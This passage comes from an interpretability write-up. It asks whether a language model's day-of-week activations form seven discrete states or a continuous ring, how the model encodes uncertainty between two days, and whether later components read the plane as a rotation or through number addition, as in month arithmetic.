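They then looked for something that the points between days might represent. Clock times shifted the days by at most 6.3°, while neighboring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts similar to those from clock times. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance outside the plane, along the direction that separates late from early, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

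In natural text, the activations for the seven days form separate clusters once the shift they share is subtracted. Before this subtraction, they seemed to fill the gaps between days, because the typical scatter for one day was 0.65 times the circle's radius and neighboring days were only 0.90 apart. Gupta and colleagues put each of the seven days into the same text and found that the context mostly moved all seven together. Subtracting this shared shift reduced the scatter to 0.23.

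The shared shift also makes the simple reader from the start of this section unreliable. If the scatter were normal and equal in all directions, choosing the nearest day in this plane would be wrong about a third of the time. The model must correct for the context or also use other dimensions.

These results favor seven discrete states over a continuous ring, but they cover only the days of the week. Gupta and colleagues note that a concept with a fixed set of values is especially likely to look discrete, and they suggest testing colour next. The natural-text experiment was also unlikely to find intermediate values, because it read every activation at a word that names one day. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to compare how well different shapes fit the activations for other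 concepts. In tasks about time, it found circles, lines and clusters for different features.

### Several days at once

Independent features can be active together, while a variable has one value at a time. A prompt that mentions both Monday and Wednesday can show which of these applies. If each day's vector has length 1, the result would point at Tuesday whether the model added or averaged the two vectors, but the average would have a length of 0.62.

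To study uncertainty, Gupta and colleagues used prompts of this kind, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." They read the activation at the full stop. As the prompt became less certain, the activation moved toward the center but stayed close to one of the two days. At an even split, it was 21% to 27% closer to the center than when the prompt was certain, but no further from the nearest spoke.

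So the model didn't combine the two days as it would two independent features. The plane seems to hold one variable with seven values and a strength. But uncertainty between two days differs from both being true, so prompts such as "The shop is closed on Monday and Wednesday" would be a useful further test. If the model stores both days, it must keep the second one outside this plane or at another token.

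### Reading the plane as a whole

A later component might also use both coordinates of the plane together. To find the day two days later, it could rotate the activation by 103°, using the same 2 × 2 matrix for all seven days. If it instead read each day separately, it would need a rule for each one. To tell which method a component uses, one could restrict its weights to the plane and check whether they act like a rotation, with two similar singular values, or respond mainly along the directions of particular days.

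Llama-3.1-8B seems to calculate with months by adding numbers, not by rotating around a circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that the model answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It uses the same addition mechanism for other tasks, with features that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps instead of every 12. Engels and colleagues changed the model's answer by changing the circle, but this could still happen if later layers use the circle only to identify the starting month.

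Small networks can use such a plane as a whole. Prieto and colleagues trained one on modular addition, where the inputs have no correlations that could produce a circle. The network had 94% accuracy with only the sine and cosine directions and 3% without them. They call these value-coding features, because a linear readout gives a number, such as a coordinate, and not just whether a word is present. They suggest checking whether a structure follows the correlations in the data. If it does, superposition can explain it, but if it appears without them, the model probably built it for a calculation. This test doesn't settle the case of the months, because they are correlated in text and a model may also need to calculate with them.
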